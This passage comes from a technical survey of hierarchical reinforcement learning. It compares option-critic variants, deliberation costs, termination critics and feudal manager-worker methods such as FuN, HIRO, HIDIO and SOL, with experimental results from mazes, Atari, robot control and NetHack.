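With eight options, most of the remaining errors come from the manager, which picks a stuck option in 42.7 percent of cells even though a better one is available. Going from one option to eight raises the share of cells where the manager picks a usable option by only 12 percentage points, yet trips become 77 percent shorter. A likely reason is that the manager still chose at random 10 percent of the time during the test. Random choices can't help when every option is stuck, but when one is usable, the manager will eventually pick it by chance.

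The options tend to get stuck in the same cells. If they failed independently, all eight would be stuck in about 1.5 percent of cells. The measured figure is 3.9 percent, which is what 6.2 independent options would produce. When the only reward was at the goal, the eight options were equivalent to 4.1 independent ones. Liu and Jing summarize a set of options as equivalent to about half as many independent ones, which fits the goal-only case better than the first.

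Backups lose their value once the subpolicies work. In the experiment with two branches, restoring exploration shortened the trip by 251 steps with one option, 86 with two and 10 with four. With eight, it made the trip about 4 steps longer. When Liu and Jing used random moves in training with a reward of −1 per move, adding options made performance steadily worse:

| Options | Trained without random moves | Trained with random moves |
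|---|---|---|
| 1 | 963.2 steps | 36.5 steps |
| 2 | 822.3 steps | 45.2 steps |
| 4 | 384.4 steps | 55.1 steps |
| 8 | 122.5 steps | 85.0 steps |

Eight options have to share 1,000 episodes of experience, and the manager has to learn which ones to rely on. Under the rule with frequent random jumps, using eight exploring options instead of one raised the share of stuck cells in a typical option by 21 percentage points. Redundant options still reduced the number of cells where every option was stuck, but this no longer made up for the drawbacks.

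These results show that a rising score is poor evidence for a division of labor. An engineer can check whether the extra options contributed to the score by testing whether a single option with enough exploration does as well. The results come from one maze with a fixed goal, so several subpolicies might still be useful for later tasks.

### Are the differences useful?

Subpolicies can share control evenly and still be alike. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) notes that load balancing controls how much a network uses each expert, not what the expert learns. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) links the standard load-balancing penalty to greater redundancy, because many experts receive similar tokens.

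Subpolicies that behave differently may still not be useful. In a corridor with one exit, a subpolicy that walks away from the exit differs from the others but doesn't help. A difference is useful only if it improves the system's performance on the task it trained for or on a later one.

Kamat and Precup reward differences directly. Their method, Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic, replaces the task reward R with

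(1 − c)R + cB,

where B is larger when the options' action probabilities differ more in the current state, and c sets its weight. A second version also replaces the termination gradient. In that version, β rises in states where B is above its recent average and falls where B is below it. Options therefore tend to end where the choice between them matters most for behavior. They cannot all drift toward ending everywhere, because B cannot be above average in every state.

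Kamat and Precup tested the second version in the four rooms with four options and 300 runs. It learned the first task about as fast as option-critic and recovered faster after the goal moved, with an advantage of almost 70 steps. In the simulated robot tasks, the new method kept both options active, whereas option-critic had kept using only one. It also scored higher than option-critic and PPO, a standard flat algorithm, although it learned more slowly at first because it had to train both options.

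Some of these differences look useful. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end, control passed between the options in the stem, before the robot had committed to a side. But when the experimenters removed the goal that the robot visited most, option-critic recovered better at first and fell behind only later. The bonus does not depend on whether both behaviors are good, so it can reward a useless difference as much as a useful one. All the methods already used an entropy bonus, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from repairing stuck options. The gains could still come from better exploration during training rather than a lasting division of labor.

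Liu and Jing suggest a more specific test for diversity methods, which is to measure how much they raise the effective number of independent options while the actual number stays fixed. This would show whether one option can succeed where another fails. Behaving differently would not be enough, since an option that is wrong everywhere provides no backup.

*Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) trains options to attend to different parts of the observation. Each option multiplies every part of the observation by a learned weight between 0 and 1. Its moves, its value estimates and when it ends all depend on this weighted observation. Training adjusts the weights to increase the option's value, but penalizes similar weights in different options and abrupt changes in an option's weights along the robot's path. In the paper's four-rooms test, the observation has one entry per cell,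 so an option's weights form a map of the areas it attends to.

In one example with four options, ordinary option-critic used one option 88 percent of the time, another 12 percent and the other two never. With attention, the shares were 19.5, 34.3, 8.1 and 38.1 percent. The more even split is weak evidence that the options are useful, because the training objective directly pushes them to attend to different areas. Chunduru and Precup's transfer tests are stronger evidence. After 30,000 episodes, they froze the main body of the network and either moved the goal or blocked a doorway. Over ten runs, the attention version recovered faster. Ordinary option-critic failed completely in several of the runs with a blocked doorway. The attention version's options mostly kept their areas and behavior, so the system could reuse what it had learned and change only the parts that no longer worked.

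The benefit was smaller in Atari games. With two options and five seeds per game, agents with attention learned at a similar speed and reached slightly better final scores. In the submarine game Seaquest, one option's attention appeared to focus on fish and divers near the middle of the screen, and the other's on the oxygen bar and objects appearing at the edges. This makes the division easier to understand, but it does not show that the game requires it.

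A division that looks sensible can also slow learning. When Chunduru and Precup assigned one option to each of the four rooms by hand, the agent learned more slowly than with ordinary option-critic or the version with learned attention. Using two options per room helped, but learning was still slower than with either. They explain that fixed areas take away the manager's choice and require every option to work well. Liu and Jing's results suggest that having only one option per room also slows learning because a stuck option has no backup.

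Klissarov and Precup instead try to keep all the options learning. Their method can update every option after each move, weighted by the chance that it would have been in control:

weight of option o = β μ(o | s) + (1 − β) [o was already running]

Here μ is the manager's policy, β is the probability that the running option ends, and the bracket equals 1 for the running option and 0 for the others. If β is 0.2 and the manager is equally likely to choose either of two options, the running option gets a weight of 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. If β falls to 0.01, the other option's weight falls to 0.005.

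The weights always add up to 1, so the method does not give a neglected option more total weight on average. It replaces occasional full updates with small, regular ones and lets an option learn from moves that another option made, which makes learning steadier. But it does little for the other options once one option almost never ends, because they then have almost no weight.

In the four rooms, the method matched option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes, averaged over 50 runs. Updating every option after every move also made the options more alike. Klissarov and Precup therefore add a setting for how often to update all the options instead of only the one in control. Intermediate values preserved more diversity in the four rooms, but on a simpler control task with a different kind of value estimate, they found no clear link between more shared updates and less diversity.

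On a simulated walking robot, Klissarov and Precup's method scored 617 with two options, 574 with four and 535 with eight. A version of option-critic that learns where each option should start scored 326, 238 and 212. Shared updates improved learning, but neither method benefited from extra options. In another task, one option learned to walk forward and the other to go around walls, which is a visible and plausibly useful division. They still found degenerate solutions with some random seeds and learning rates.

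*Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (2020) also trains all the options, but from stored experience. Its algorithm, HO2, calculates how likely each option was to be active at each step of a recorded sequence, then uses these probabilities to train the manager, the subpolicies and the rules for ending them together. On standard robot-control benchmarks, HO2 matched or beat earlier option methods. Some of that advantage came from reusing old data, since a flat agent that did the same also matched or beat the earlier option methods that learned only from fresh experience.

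A harder test, in which a robot arm had to stack blocks using camera images, separated the effects more clearly. A system that could choose among several subpolicies at every step did better than a flat agent, and HO2, which could also keep a subpolicy running, did better still. Options trained on easier tasks also helped the system learn the hardest one, and limiting the number of switches between them improved performance. The same limit had little effect when the system learned from scratch.

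A manager can use its options more evenly without the options becoming much more specialized. In a further experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach one of three targets. Telling only the manager which target was correct raised the entropy of option use, a measure of how evenly the system spreads its choices, from 1.60 to 2.22. The options' actions became only slightly easier to tell apart, with their silhouette score rising from −0.12 to −0.05. A score of 1 means clearly separate groups, while a negative score means that actions tend to be closer to another option's group than to their own. Several options could therefore still have been carrying out the same skill.

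## Does charging for each handover keep subpolicies in control?

A subpolicy that has learned its job well can still lose control after one step, because training β on return gives no credit for staying in control. Harb and colleagues therefore penalize the system each time control returns to the manager, even if the manager immediately picks the same subpolicy again. They call this penalty a deliberation cost.

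### Why a handover might have a price

The argument for the charge comes from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's approach to decision making by agents with limited time and computing power. Harb and colleagues assume that choosing an option takes slow deliberation, while following one is fast and takes almost no computation. For example, a manager might have to run a large network or simulate where each option would lead. On this view, good options are the ones that let an agent learn and plan faster.

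Longer options spread the charge over more steps. If an option continues with probability p after each move, a charge of c per ending averages (1 − γp)c per step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the average is c for an option that ends after every move, about 0.11c for one that continues 90 percent of the time, and about 0.02c for one that continues 99 percent of the time.

Harb and colleagues first state the problem as maximizing return while keeping the total deliberation cost under a limit. Solving that version is expensive and does not suit learning from experience, so they subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed price:

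J = E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ₊₁ − cγβ(sₜ₊₁, oₜ))]

The extra γ only makes the algebra tidier. Differentiating J gives the termination gradient from before with one change, in which the charge joins the option advantage:

∂J/∂ϑ = −Σ μ(s, o) (A(s, o) + c) ∂β(s, o)/∂ϑ

An option now has to be worse than the alternative by more than c before training pushes it to end.

### The two options with a charge

In the earlier example, the east option was worth 0.81 and the north option 0.80. If choosing again is worth the maximum, 0.81, the charge has these effects:

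| Charge c | East: A + c | North: A + c | Effect on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | No change for east, rises for north |
| 0.005 | +0.005 | −0.005 | Falls for east, rises for north |
| 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 | Falls for both |

A charge of 0.02 exceeds the gap between the options, so training pushes both to continue. With the same learning rate and starting point as before, β falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after about 2,700 arrivals for east and 5,300 for north. The charge also protects against noise, so the east option's β no longer rises if the critic briefly rates that option 0.01 too low.

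The drawback is that the robot keeps following the north option although east is better. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and the discount factor is 0.99, a loss of 0.02 from a value of 0.81 is equivalent to a detour of two or three steps. Far from the goal, where values are around 0.20, the same loss is equivalent to about ten steps. With a fixed charge, the robot therefore accepts longer detours early in the trip than near its end.

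If the charge is larger than every gap along the route, no option ever ends, so one subpolicy runs for the whole task. In the four rooms, this is also the best possible outcome under the new objective, because a single subpolicy can earn the maximum return without incurring a charge, while four workers that hand over at the doorways earn the same return minus the charges. The two solutions were tied before, and any positive charge makes the division of labor the worse one. The charge can preserve a division only if something else makes a single subpolicy worse, such as a network too small to learn the whole route or too little training time.

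### Results on Atari games

Harb and colleagues tested the charge with A2OC, a version of option-critic in which several copies of the agent, usually 16, play at once. The agents learned from grayscale screen images for up to 80 million frames per game. The manager explored 10 percent of the time, and the subpolicies had an entropy bonus of 0.01.

They tried two ways of counting the charge. In the "next ending only" version, the critic estimates values from game rewards alone, and the algorithm adds c to the option advantage. Bacon and colleagues' earlier correction of 0.01 is a special case of this version. In the "all later endings" version, the critic's value estimates also include the charges the agent will incur later in the game.

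| Charge | Endings counted | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.010 | Next only | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.020 | Next only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.030 | Next only | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.005 | All later | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.010 | All later | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| 0.015 | All later | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
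| 0.020 | All later | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| 0.025 | All later | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| 0.030 | All later | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

With a charge of 0.02 on the next ending only, the agent outscored the version without a charge on all four games. Results were erratic when the charge was not limited to the next ending. In Asterix, raising the charge from 0.025 to 0.030 cut the score from 8,700 to 2,450, and in Hero the agent scored no points with a charge of 0.005. The table has one score per setting and no measure of spread, so some of these jumps may be due to chance.

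Harb and colleagues report the average probability of termination instead of option lengths. Without a charge, this probability reached 100 percent. Larger charges quickly lowered it, by different amounts in different games. In the maze game Amidar, an agent trained with a charge behaved much as a designer would want. It kept the same option over long stretches and ended it mainly at intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

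The scores provide less evidence about whether the division of labor was worth having. A3C, the flat algorithm on which A2OC builds, had published scores of 284 on Amidar, 6,723 on Asterix, 552 on Breakout and 28,766 on Hero. The best agents trained with the charge beat it on Amidar and Asterix but fell well short on Breakout and Hero, although the two sets of scores come from different test procedures. The charge clearly fixed some of the problems that option-critic itself had caused.

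### Ending options in predictable places

Harutyunyan and colleagues removed reward from the training of β altogether. In their method, the Termination Critic, return still trains the manager and the subpolicies, but each option learns to end in as few different states as possible. The objective is to minimize the entropy of an option's final state:

H(X | o) = −Σ P(x | o) log P(x | o)

P(x | o) is the probability that option o ends in state x, averaged over its starting states. An option that ends equally often at each of four doorways has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy is about 0.47 bits if the option ends at one doorway 90 percent of the time and at another 10 percent, and zero if it always ends at the same doorway.

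Because the objective averages over starting states, it discourages constant switching without any charge. An option that ends after every move is perfectly predictable from any one cell, but if it starts in many cells, it also ends in many cells, so its entropy is high. The objective does not similarly rule out the opposite collapse, where an option never ends, because the entropy has no meaning for such an option. Harutyunyan and colleagues assume that every option eventually ends. They saw no collapse of this kind in their experiments, but they describe guaranteeing its absence in general as an open problem.

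To train β, the algorithm learns a model that predicts where each option will end from any state. It then compares the current state with the places where the option would otherwise stop, raising β if the option ends in the current state more often and lowering β if it ends there less often. A second term corrects for where the option started. The objective doesn't reward ending at doorways or other useful locations over ending elsewhere, since an option that always ends in the same state has zero entropy, whichever state that is. In a three-state example, the algorithm settled on the state the option visited most, provided that β there did not start too low.

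The main test used the image version of the four rooms with a moving goal, where A2OC's options had drifted toward either always ending or never ending despite the deliberation cost. Only the manager's value estimates used the goal's location. The Termination Critic's options mostly ended in small, distinct regions, and it learned faster than A2OC throughout training. The comparison of learning speed averages over all settings tried, including several deliberation costs for A2OC, so it partly measures how much a badly chosen cost slows A2OC's learning.

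Harutyunyan and colleagues also gave the learned options to a planner that could use them alongside single moves. They averaged the quality of its plans over ten rounds of calculation and every possible goal. A2OC's options improved the plans only slightly over single moves alone. The Termination Critic's options did about as well as the better of the hand-built sets whose options each led to a randomly chosen cell. This result is direct evidence that the Termination Critic's options are reusable, though only in one small maze. The objective doesn't prevent two options from ending in the same place, and the variety they observed came from training on several goals.

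### Repair or stopgap?

Liu and Jing call both methods stopgaps. They think the objective itself makes β drift toward 1, so holding β below 1 doesn't remove the cause.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) supports this view of the deliberation cost. It shows that if the system learns a separate charge for each state and option by maximizing return minus charges, the best charge is always zero. With the policies held fixed, the charge does not affect the robot's behavior or return and only subtracts from the total, so every update that changes the charge lowers it. A charge therefore lasts only if the designer sets it or trains it toward some other target.

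The charge also does not help exploration. In Liu and Jing's bandit example, the termination test did not trigger a switch because it compared 1/2 for the bad option with 0 for the good one. A charge would raise the 1/2 to 1/2 + c, making a switch even harder to trigger.

The objection applies less to the Termination Critic, which trains β without using reward, so a temporary lead for another option cannot make the current one more likely to end. The subpolicies still train on return, which does not depend on how they divide the work, but the specific cause of the drift is gone. Liu and Jing note that their theorems cover only termination rules trained on return. Both remedies change the objective, and Liu and Jing leave open whether a similar analysis could show that either helps.

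A defender of the deliberation cost can reply that return alone was the wrong objective. If every handover uses computing time, the objective should account for that time, and the charge does so. Klissarov and colleagues likewise treat computation as a separate goal that an agent must trade off against reward and the amount of experience it needs. Communication can use resources too. Harb and colleagues point out that a manager can save bandwidth by sending another agent the name of an option instead of every detail, and in teams of language models a handover can also cost money and cause delay.

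*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* describes language models in which frequent switching causes an easily identified delay. Mixture-of-experts models switch experts at nearly every token. If the model is too large for the GPU's memory, the computer has to keep moving experts in and out, and the switches are too frequent for the usual methods to hide the delay. The paper adds to each layer a controller that learns when to change the set of experts, using option-critic with a deliberation cost, which is a penalty for each switch. A designer could set this penalty by measuring the delay.

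The reply is much weaker for the Atari agents. Their network processed the whole screen to choose each move, whether or not an option had ended, so choosing a new option added very little computation, and the charge was a training aid. Even when handovers do require substantial extra computation, that only justifies having fewer of them. If one subpolicy can do the whole job, leaving it in permanent control uses the least computation, so a designer who wanted separate skills or readable decisions needs another reason to keep the subpolicies apart.

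### Choosing the charge

The charge is in units of reward, so its effect depends on how large the task's values are. Harb and colleagues chose their range of charges to suit the scale of values in their games, and note that games with many high rewards need a larger charge. Harutyunyan and colleagues found the method highly sensitive to the size of the charge, which Chunduru and Precup call hard to interpret.

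Long commitments have drawbacks that a charge on handovers does not include. In *When to Re-Commit*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) study how many actions a vision-language system should carry out before it looks again and replans. Replanning too often is wasteful, but errors build up while the system acts without looking. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* analyzes a similar tradeoff mathematically for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world. It derives the best termination probability from the deliberation cost and the size of the model's errors, which come from learning on limited data and from an outside influence that changes unobserved while an option runs. Designers can use this result to decide how long options should last once they know the deliberation cost, but it does not help them choose that cost when there is no real one to measure.

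Two later methods replace the hand-picked constant. *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture* (Leal, Melchiades and Ramos, 2025) sets the charge to 1/(1 + n), where n grows while the agent stays with the same option and returns to zero when it changes. The charge is therefore 1 just after a change, then 1/2, then 1/3. Compared with option-critic without any charge, average training reward over ten runs per task rose from 329 to 415 on a pole-balancing task, from 191 to 226 on a simulated moon landing, from 681 to 1,287 on a four-legged robot and from 1,738 to 2,001 on a two-legged running robot. This comparison does not show that the formula beats a well-chosen constant.

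The formula still contains a constant, the 1 in its numerator. In a maze where the only reward is 1 at the goal, the values of two options can't differ by more than 1, so no difference in value can justify ending an option just after the agent switches to it. Leal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may come to depend too heavily on one option.

Ammoura and colleagues instead train the charge to match the current option's lead over the best other option, or zero if it has no lead. In the two-option example, the charge is 0.01 for east and 0 for north. Adding these charges to the advantages of 0 and −0.01 gives +0.01 for east and −0.01 for north, so training pushes the better option to continue and the worse one to end. β can now recover after the critic's ranking temporarily flips. The charge also adjusts to the scale of the rewards.

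The comparison used the four rooms, with four options and random starts and goals. Each of the ten runs had 5,000 training episodes and 100 test episodes, and every method always reached the goal.

| Method | Steps to goal (± standard deviation) | Average option length |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 steps |
| Fixed charge, 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.7 steps |
| Fixed charge, 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 steps |
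| Leal and colleagues' formula | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 steps |
| Learned charge | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 steps |

The formula produced by far the longest options and the longest trips, as expected from its large initial charge. The learned charge gave the shortest trips, but its options still lasted only three steps on average. Ammoura and colleagues say these results do not show that the options specialized. They also did not test an agent with only one option and enough exploration, which solved Liu and Jing's version of the maze without any division of labor.

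In a second task, a ball had to roll past obstacles to a goal, and the experimenters moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the agent reached the new goal 52 percent of the time with the learned charge, 18 percent with a fixed charge, and 15 percent with the formula. The agent earned 10,000 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 or 5 for each step, while the fixed charge was only 0.02. Unless the program rescaled the rewards, that charge was too small to matter, so comparing it with the learned charge was nearly the same as comparing the learned charge with no charge.

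Learning the charge removes one setting but adds a predictor with its own learning rate. The learned charge also depends on the critic ranking the options correctly. It is learned from value estimates that it also affects, and Ammoura and colleagues have no proof that the charge and the estimates converge together.

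## Does giving each level its own objective keep them apart?

With a penalty for handovers, every subpolicy still trains on the task's reward and gains nothing from having a job of its own. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a worker earned its reward for carrying out its manager's order. Several later methods use this arrangement with neural networks. They train the manager on the task reward and the worker on an intrinsic reward calculated from the worker's own behavior. A worker that ignores its orders then loses reward even if the robot reaches the goal. Most of these methods drop Dayan and Hinton's other rule, information hiding, and let both levels see the full state.

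### Goals as directions

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues built FuN, a network that plays video games from screen images. Its manager turns each image into a list of numbers, s, a learned summary of the game's state. It then outputs a goal g, a direction in which this summary should change over the next c = 10 steps.

The worker's intrinsic reward measures how well recent changes match recent goals:

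rₜ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c

The cosine is 1 if the change points along the goal, 0 if it is at a right angle to it and −1 if it points the opposite way. If the goal is (1, 0) and the summary changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. The size of the change doesn't affect the cosine. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as goals because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many situations.

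The manager learns from the game's reward. Its update is proportional to

A ∇ cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ),

where A is how much better the return was than the manager expected. After a good result, the goal turns toward the direction in which the state actually moved, and after a bad one it turns away. The manager can therefore learn where the game should go without learning which buttons to press.

An engineer could also train FuN with a single gradient that runs from the worker's actions back through the goal and into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues block that gradient because it would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning". The gradient would change a goal in whatever way improved the worker's next action. The vector (1, 0) could become a signal to fire, with no connection to any change in the game's state, and the manager would be more layers of the worker's network.

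The FuN paper tested this by training the same network without the intrinsic reward and with the gradient passing from worker to manager. This version still learned to some degree but scored much lower than FuN. Because it changes two things at once, the drop may come from the missing intrinsic reward as much as from the gradient. The test also compared only scores, so it does not show directly that the goals lost their meaning.

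Other evidence suggests that FuN's goals had meaning. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, two of the states the goals pointed to most often were at the ladder and the key, which other researchers had earlier hand-picked as subgoals. In Seaquest, holding one goal fixed for a whole game kept the submarine in a particular area, and one goal made it surface for air. Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained agents that repeated each action four times, then moved them to a version of the game without repeats. After more training, the transferred FuN outscored a transferred flat agent and both kinds of agent trained from scratch. One would expect this if the manager had learned where to go separately from how the controls work.

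FuN reached about 2,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while the flat agent stayed at 400 for hundreds of millions of steps. The flat agent did better in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. These results need some caution. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* that FuN's official code was never released and that they found no independent version that reproduced the results.

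### Goals as changes in position

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used goals that need no learned summary. Their algorithm, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Every few steps the manager sets a goal, which is a desired change in the position of the ant's body and limbs. After each move from s to s′, the algorithm updates the goal and rewards the worker:

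g′ = s + g − s′  
r = −‖s + g − s′‖

For example, if the ant is at position 2 in a corridor and the goal is +5, the target is position 7. When the ant reaches position 3, the remaining goal is 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 and the reward is −4. The worker can start learning to move before the manager has found useful goals to set.

HIRO succeeded in 99 percent of trials in a maze, 92 percent in a task where the ant had to push a block out of its way, and 66 percent in one where it had to push a block into a gap and walk across. A flat agent made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues could not get any version of option-critic to work on these tasks. They think this was mainly because its subpolicies had to learn to walk from the task reward alone. FuN's learned goals scored zero on all three tasks, but the team tested them by modifying HIRO because they did not have FuN's code.

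### When the worker changes

HIRO stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. This works for the worker, whose reward depends only on the goal and where the ant went. But it is a problem for the manager, because the result of an old goal depended on how skilled the worker was at the time.

In a hypothetical corridor, a robot starts at position 0, and the manager earns a reward of 1 if the robot stops at position 2. Early in training, the worker covers only 40 percent of the distance the manager orders; later, it covers the full distance. The store holds 90 old attempts and 10 recent ones for each of two orders.

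| Order | Early worker | Present worker | Average reward in the store | True value now | Average after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | Stops at 2, reward 1 | Stops at 5, reward 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | Stops at 0.8, reward 0 | Stops at 2, reward 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

A manager that trusts the store will order +5, which now always fails. The worker's improvement has made the manager worse.

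HIRO corrects this by relabeling old orders. For each stored stretch of movement, it looks for the order that would make the present worker act as the old one did. In the corridor, it relabels the old attempts at +5 as attempts at +2, because an order of +2 would now take the robot to position 2. It relabels the old attempts at +2 as attempts at +0.8. The last column of the table shows the corrected averages.

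The algorithm tries ten candidate goals: the original one, the change that actually happened and eight random ones near that change. It picks the goal g̃ with the highest value of

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²,

where aᵢ is an action the old worker took and μ is the action the present worker would take with that goal. This is only an approximation, because none of the ten may reproduce the old behavior exactly. Nachum and colleagues also tried weighting each record by how likely the present worker would be to repeat it. That method is exact on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful.

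Without relabeling, HIRO still did fairly well, but it was clearly worse on the two tasks with blocks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared HIRO's relabeling with a simpler hindsight method in a U-shaped ant maze. Both sped up learning across five runs, and HIRO's relabeling worked better.

Relabeling the goal does not correct for timing. As the worker improves, it reaches its subgoals sooner, which matters if things around it are moving. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) therefore has the manager choose both where and when the worker should arrive.

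Engineers can avoid the problem by training the worker first and then freezing it, as they can with language-model subagents. Nachum and colleagues trained a worker on random goals for 2 million steps, froze it and trained only the manager. This beat HIRO on a simple apple-gathering task but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needs different movements at different stages. A frozen worker can't learn the new movements it needs when it reaches new places.

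Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, argue that relabeling treats only the symptoms. Their method gives the manager extra reward for goals whose outcome is predictable with the current worker. If the worker sometimes gets stuck in a narrow doorway but always reaches a nearby junction, the manager favors the junction. On the same three navigation tasks, with five runs each, their method outperformed both HIRO and the method they built on, which restricts the manager to goals within reach. Srivastava and Jerath expect less benefit in tasks without bottlenecks such as doorways.

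An outdated judgment can also keep a worker from improving. Klissarov and colleagues describe this in systems that learn where each option may start. If an option fails from some state, the system no longer starts it there, so the option never gets the practice it needs to improve in that state. They consider the instability between levels a fundamental challenge that researchers still understand poorly.

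### Skills that are easy to tell apart

A worker's reward need not refer to a target at all. In HIDIO, the method of Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options*, the manager sends the worker a short list of numbers, u, at regular intervals. The numbers have no preset meaning. A separate network, the discriminator, sees part of what the worker does and tries to work out u. The worker's reward is

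log q(u | behavior) − β log π(a | history, u),

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct u. The second term rewards varied actions, with β = 0.01.

HIDIO calculates log q as minus the squared distance between u and the discriminator's guess. If u is the single number 0.8, a guess of 0.7 makes this part of the reward −0.01, and a guess of −0.2 makes it −1. A worker that ignores u, or behaves the same way for every u, loses reward because the discriminator can't guess u well from its behavior. The objective therefore directly discourages two forms of collapse, ignored instructions and identical subpolicies.

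If the objective used only the discriminator, the worker could learn options whose movements are almost the same, because a powerful discriminator might still tell them apart. The term that rewards varied actions makes this harder. It adds randomness that hides small differences, so the worker has to make its options clearly different.

Earlier methods such as DIAYN also trained skills with a discriminator, but each skill ran for a whole episode from the starting position. HIDIO begins a new skill every few steps, so the worker can learn skills for places the robot reaches only later. The manager learns from the task reward at the same time.

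Zhang and colleagues tested HIDIO on four simulated robot tasks with rare rewards, using three runs per task. HIDIO almost always succeeded at pushing an object and reliably learned to reach a point with a robot arm. HiPPO, which trains both levels on the task reward, reached the point about 60 percent of the time at best. HIDIO succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time at driving to a goal and 30 to 40 percent of the time at kicking a ball into a goal. The other methods, including HIRO and a flat agent, did poorly on these last two tasks.

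Zhang and colleagues also tried training the worker for the first 1/16 to 1/4 of the total steps and then freezing it. A short training period was enough for the pushing task, though the results were less stable. For kicking the ball, training both levels together worked better, which agrees with HIRO's results on the harder ant tasks.

### What separate objectives cost

A worker that follows orders also follows bad ones. In the task with a movable block, walking straight ahead pushes the block into the ant's path. If the manager orders the ant forward, the worker can earn a high reward while making the task harder. Only the manager's reward reflects the mistake, and that reward doesn't show whether the manager chose a poor goal or the worker failed to carry it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem as credit assignment across levels.

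Practicing useless goals also takes up training time. When Nachum and colleagues retrained HIRO's worker on past movements paired with random goals, it learned faster at first but soon stopped improving. They suspect this happened because the worker had to learn to satisfy almost any goal instead of only the ones its manager was likely to set.

FuN reduces the damage from bad orders by giving the worker the task reward as well. Its worker maximizes R + αRᴵ, where R is the task return, Rᴵ is the intrinsic return and α is a weight. In the FuN experiments, a worker with only the intrinsic reward did better than the other simplified versions but worse than the full system. However, sharing the task reward means the worker can sometimes get a higher combined return by ignoring an order. Suppose ignoring an order would raise the task return by 1 and lower the intrinsic return by 0.8. The combined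 return would then rise whenever α is below 1.25, and Vezhnevets and colleagues tried only values between 0 and 1. FuN's design ensures that the goal always influences the worker's choice of action, but that influence may be small.

The designer also has to decide what a goal can express. HIRO's goals cover only positions, and Nachum and colleagues set their ranges by hand, allowing up to 10 units of horizontal movement and 0.5 units of vertical movement per goal. Zhang and colleagues object that such goals do not suit tasks that cannot be broken down into reaching particular states. HIDIO avoids a goal space, but its designers must still choose what the discriminator sees. They tried six inputs, including the latest action, the latest state and the change between states, and the choice affected both learning speed and final success.

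### Results at larger scale

Henaff and colleagues point out that hierarchical agents have typically trained on millions of steps, while flat agents routinely train on billions. One reason is that hierarchical agents run more slowly. On the game NetHack, Henaff's team measured 55 steps per second for a public version of HIRO and 75 for option-critic, compared with 50,000 for a flat agent. At HIRO's speed, 30 billion steps would take about 17 years.

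In Scalable Option Learning (SOL), which runs at 43,000 steps per second, the manager picks an option and how long to run it, up to 128 steps. Each option has its own fixed reward, so the manager chooses among predefined objectives instead of setting targets. In NetHack, one option earns reward for raising the score and the other for gaining health, while the manager earns reward only for the score. An option's value estimates ignore what other options will do after it ends, which removes one source of instability.

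Henaff and colleagues trained SOL for 30 billion steps and compared it with a flat agent trained only on the score reward, a flat agent trained on both the score and health rewards, and a version of SOL's hierarchy with both levels trained on the score alone. The three alternatives ended with similar scores, while SOL scored significantly higher and was still improving after about two weeks of training. The hierarchy helped only when its levels had separate rewards. Adding the health reward to a flat agent did not help, probably because it discourages the agent from fighting.

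The division of labor also lasted. Henaff and colleagues measured how much the options' choices of action overlapped, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully redundant). The overlap was 0.39 in NetHack and 0.15 and 0.02 in two smaller games. The manager called the health option more often when health was low. In one of the smaller games, the player collects gold and must reach a staircase before time runs out. There the manager learned to run the gold option for exactly 16 steps, the best length.

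SOL's options did not shrink to single steps, even though it has no deliberation cost. Henaff and colleagues explain that running an option once for 16 steps gives the manager about the same reward as running it twice for 8. The manager's entropy bonus then spreads its choices over these equivalent lengths, so it does not settle on the shortest. SOL also lacks the termination function, trained on the option advantage, that made options shrink in option-critic.

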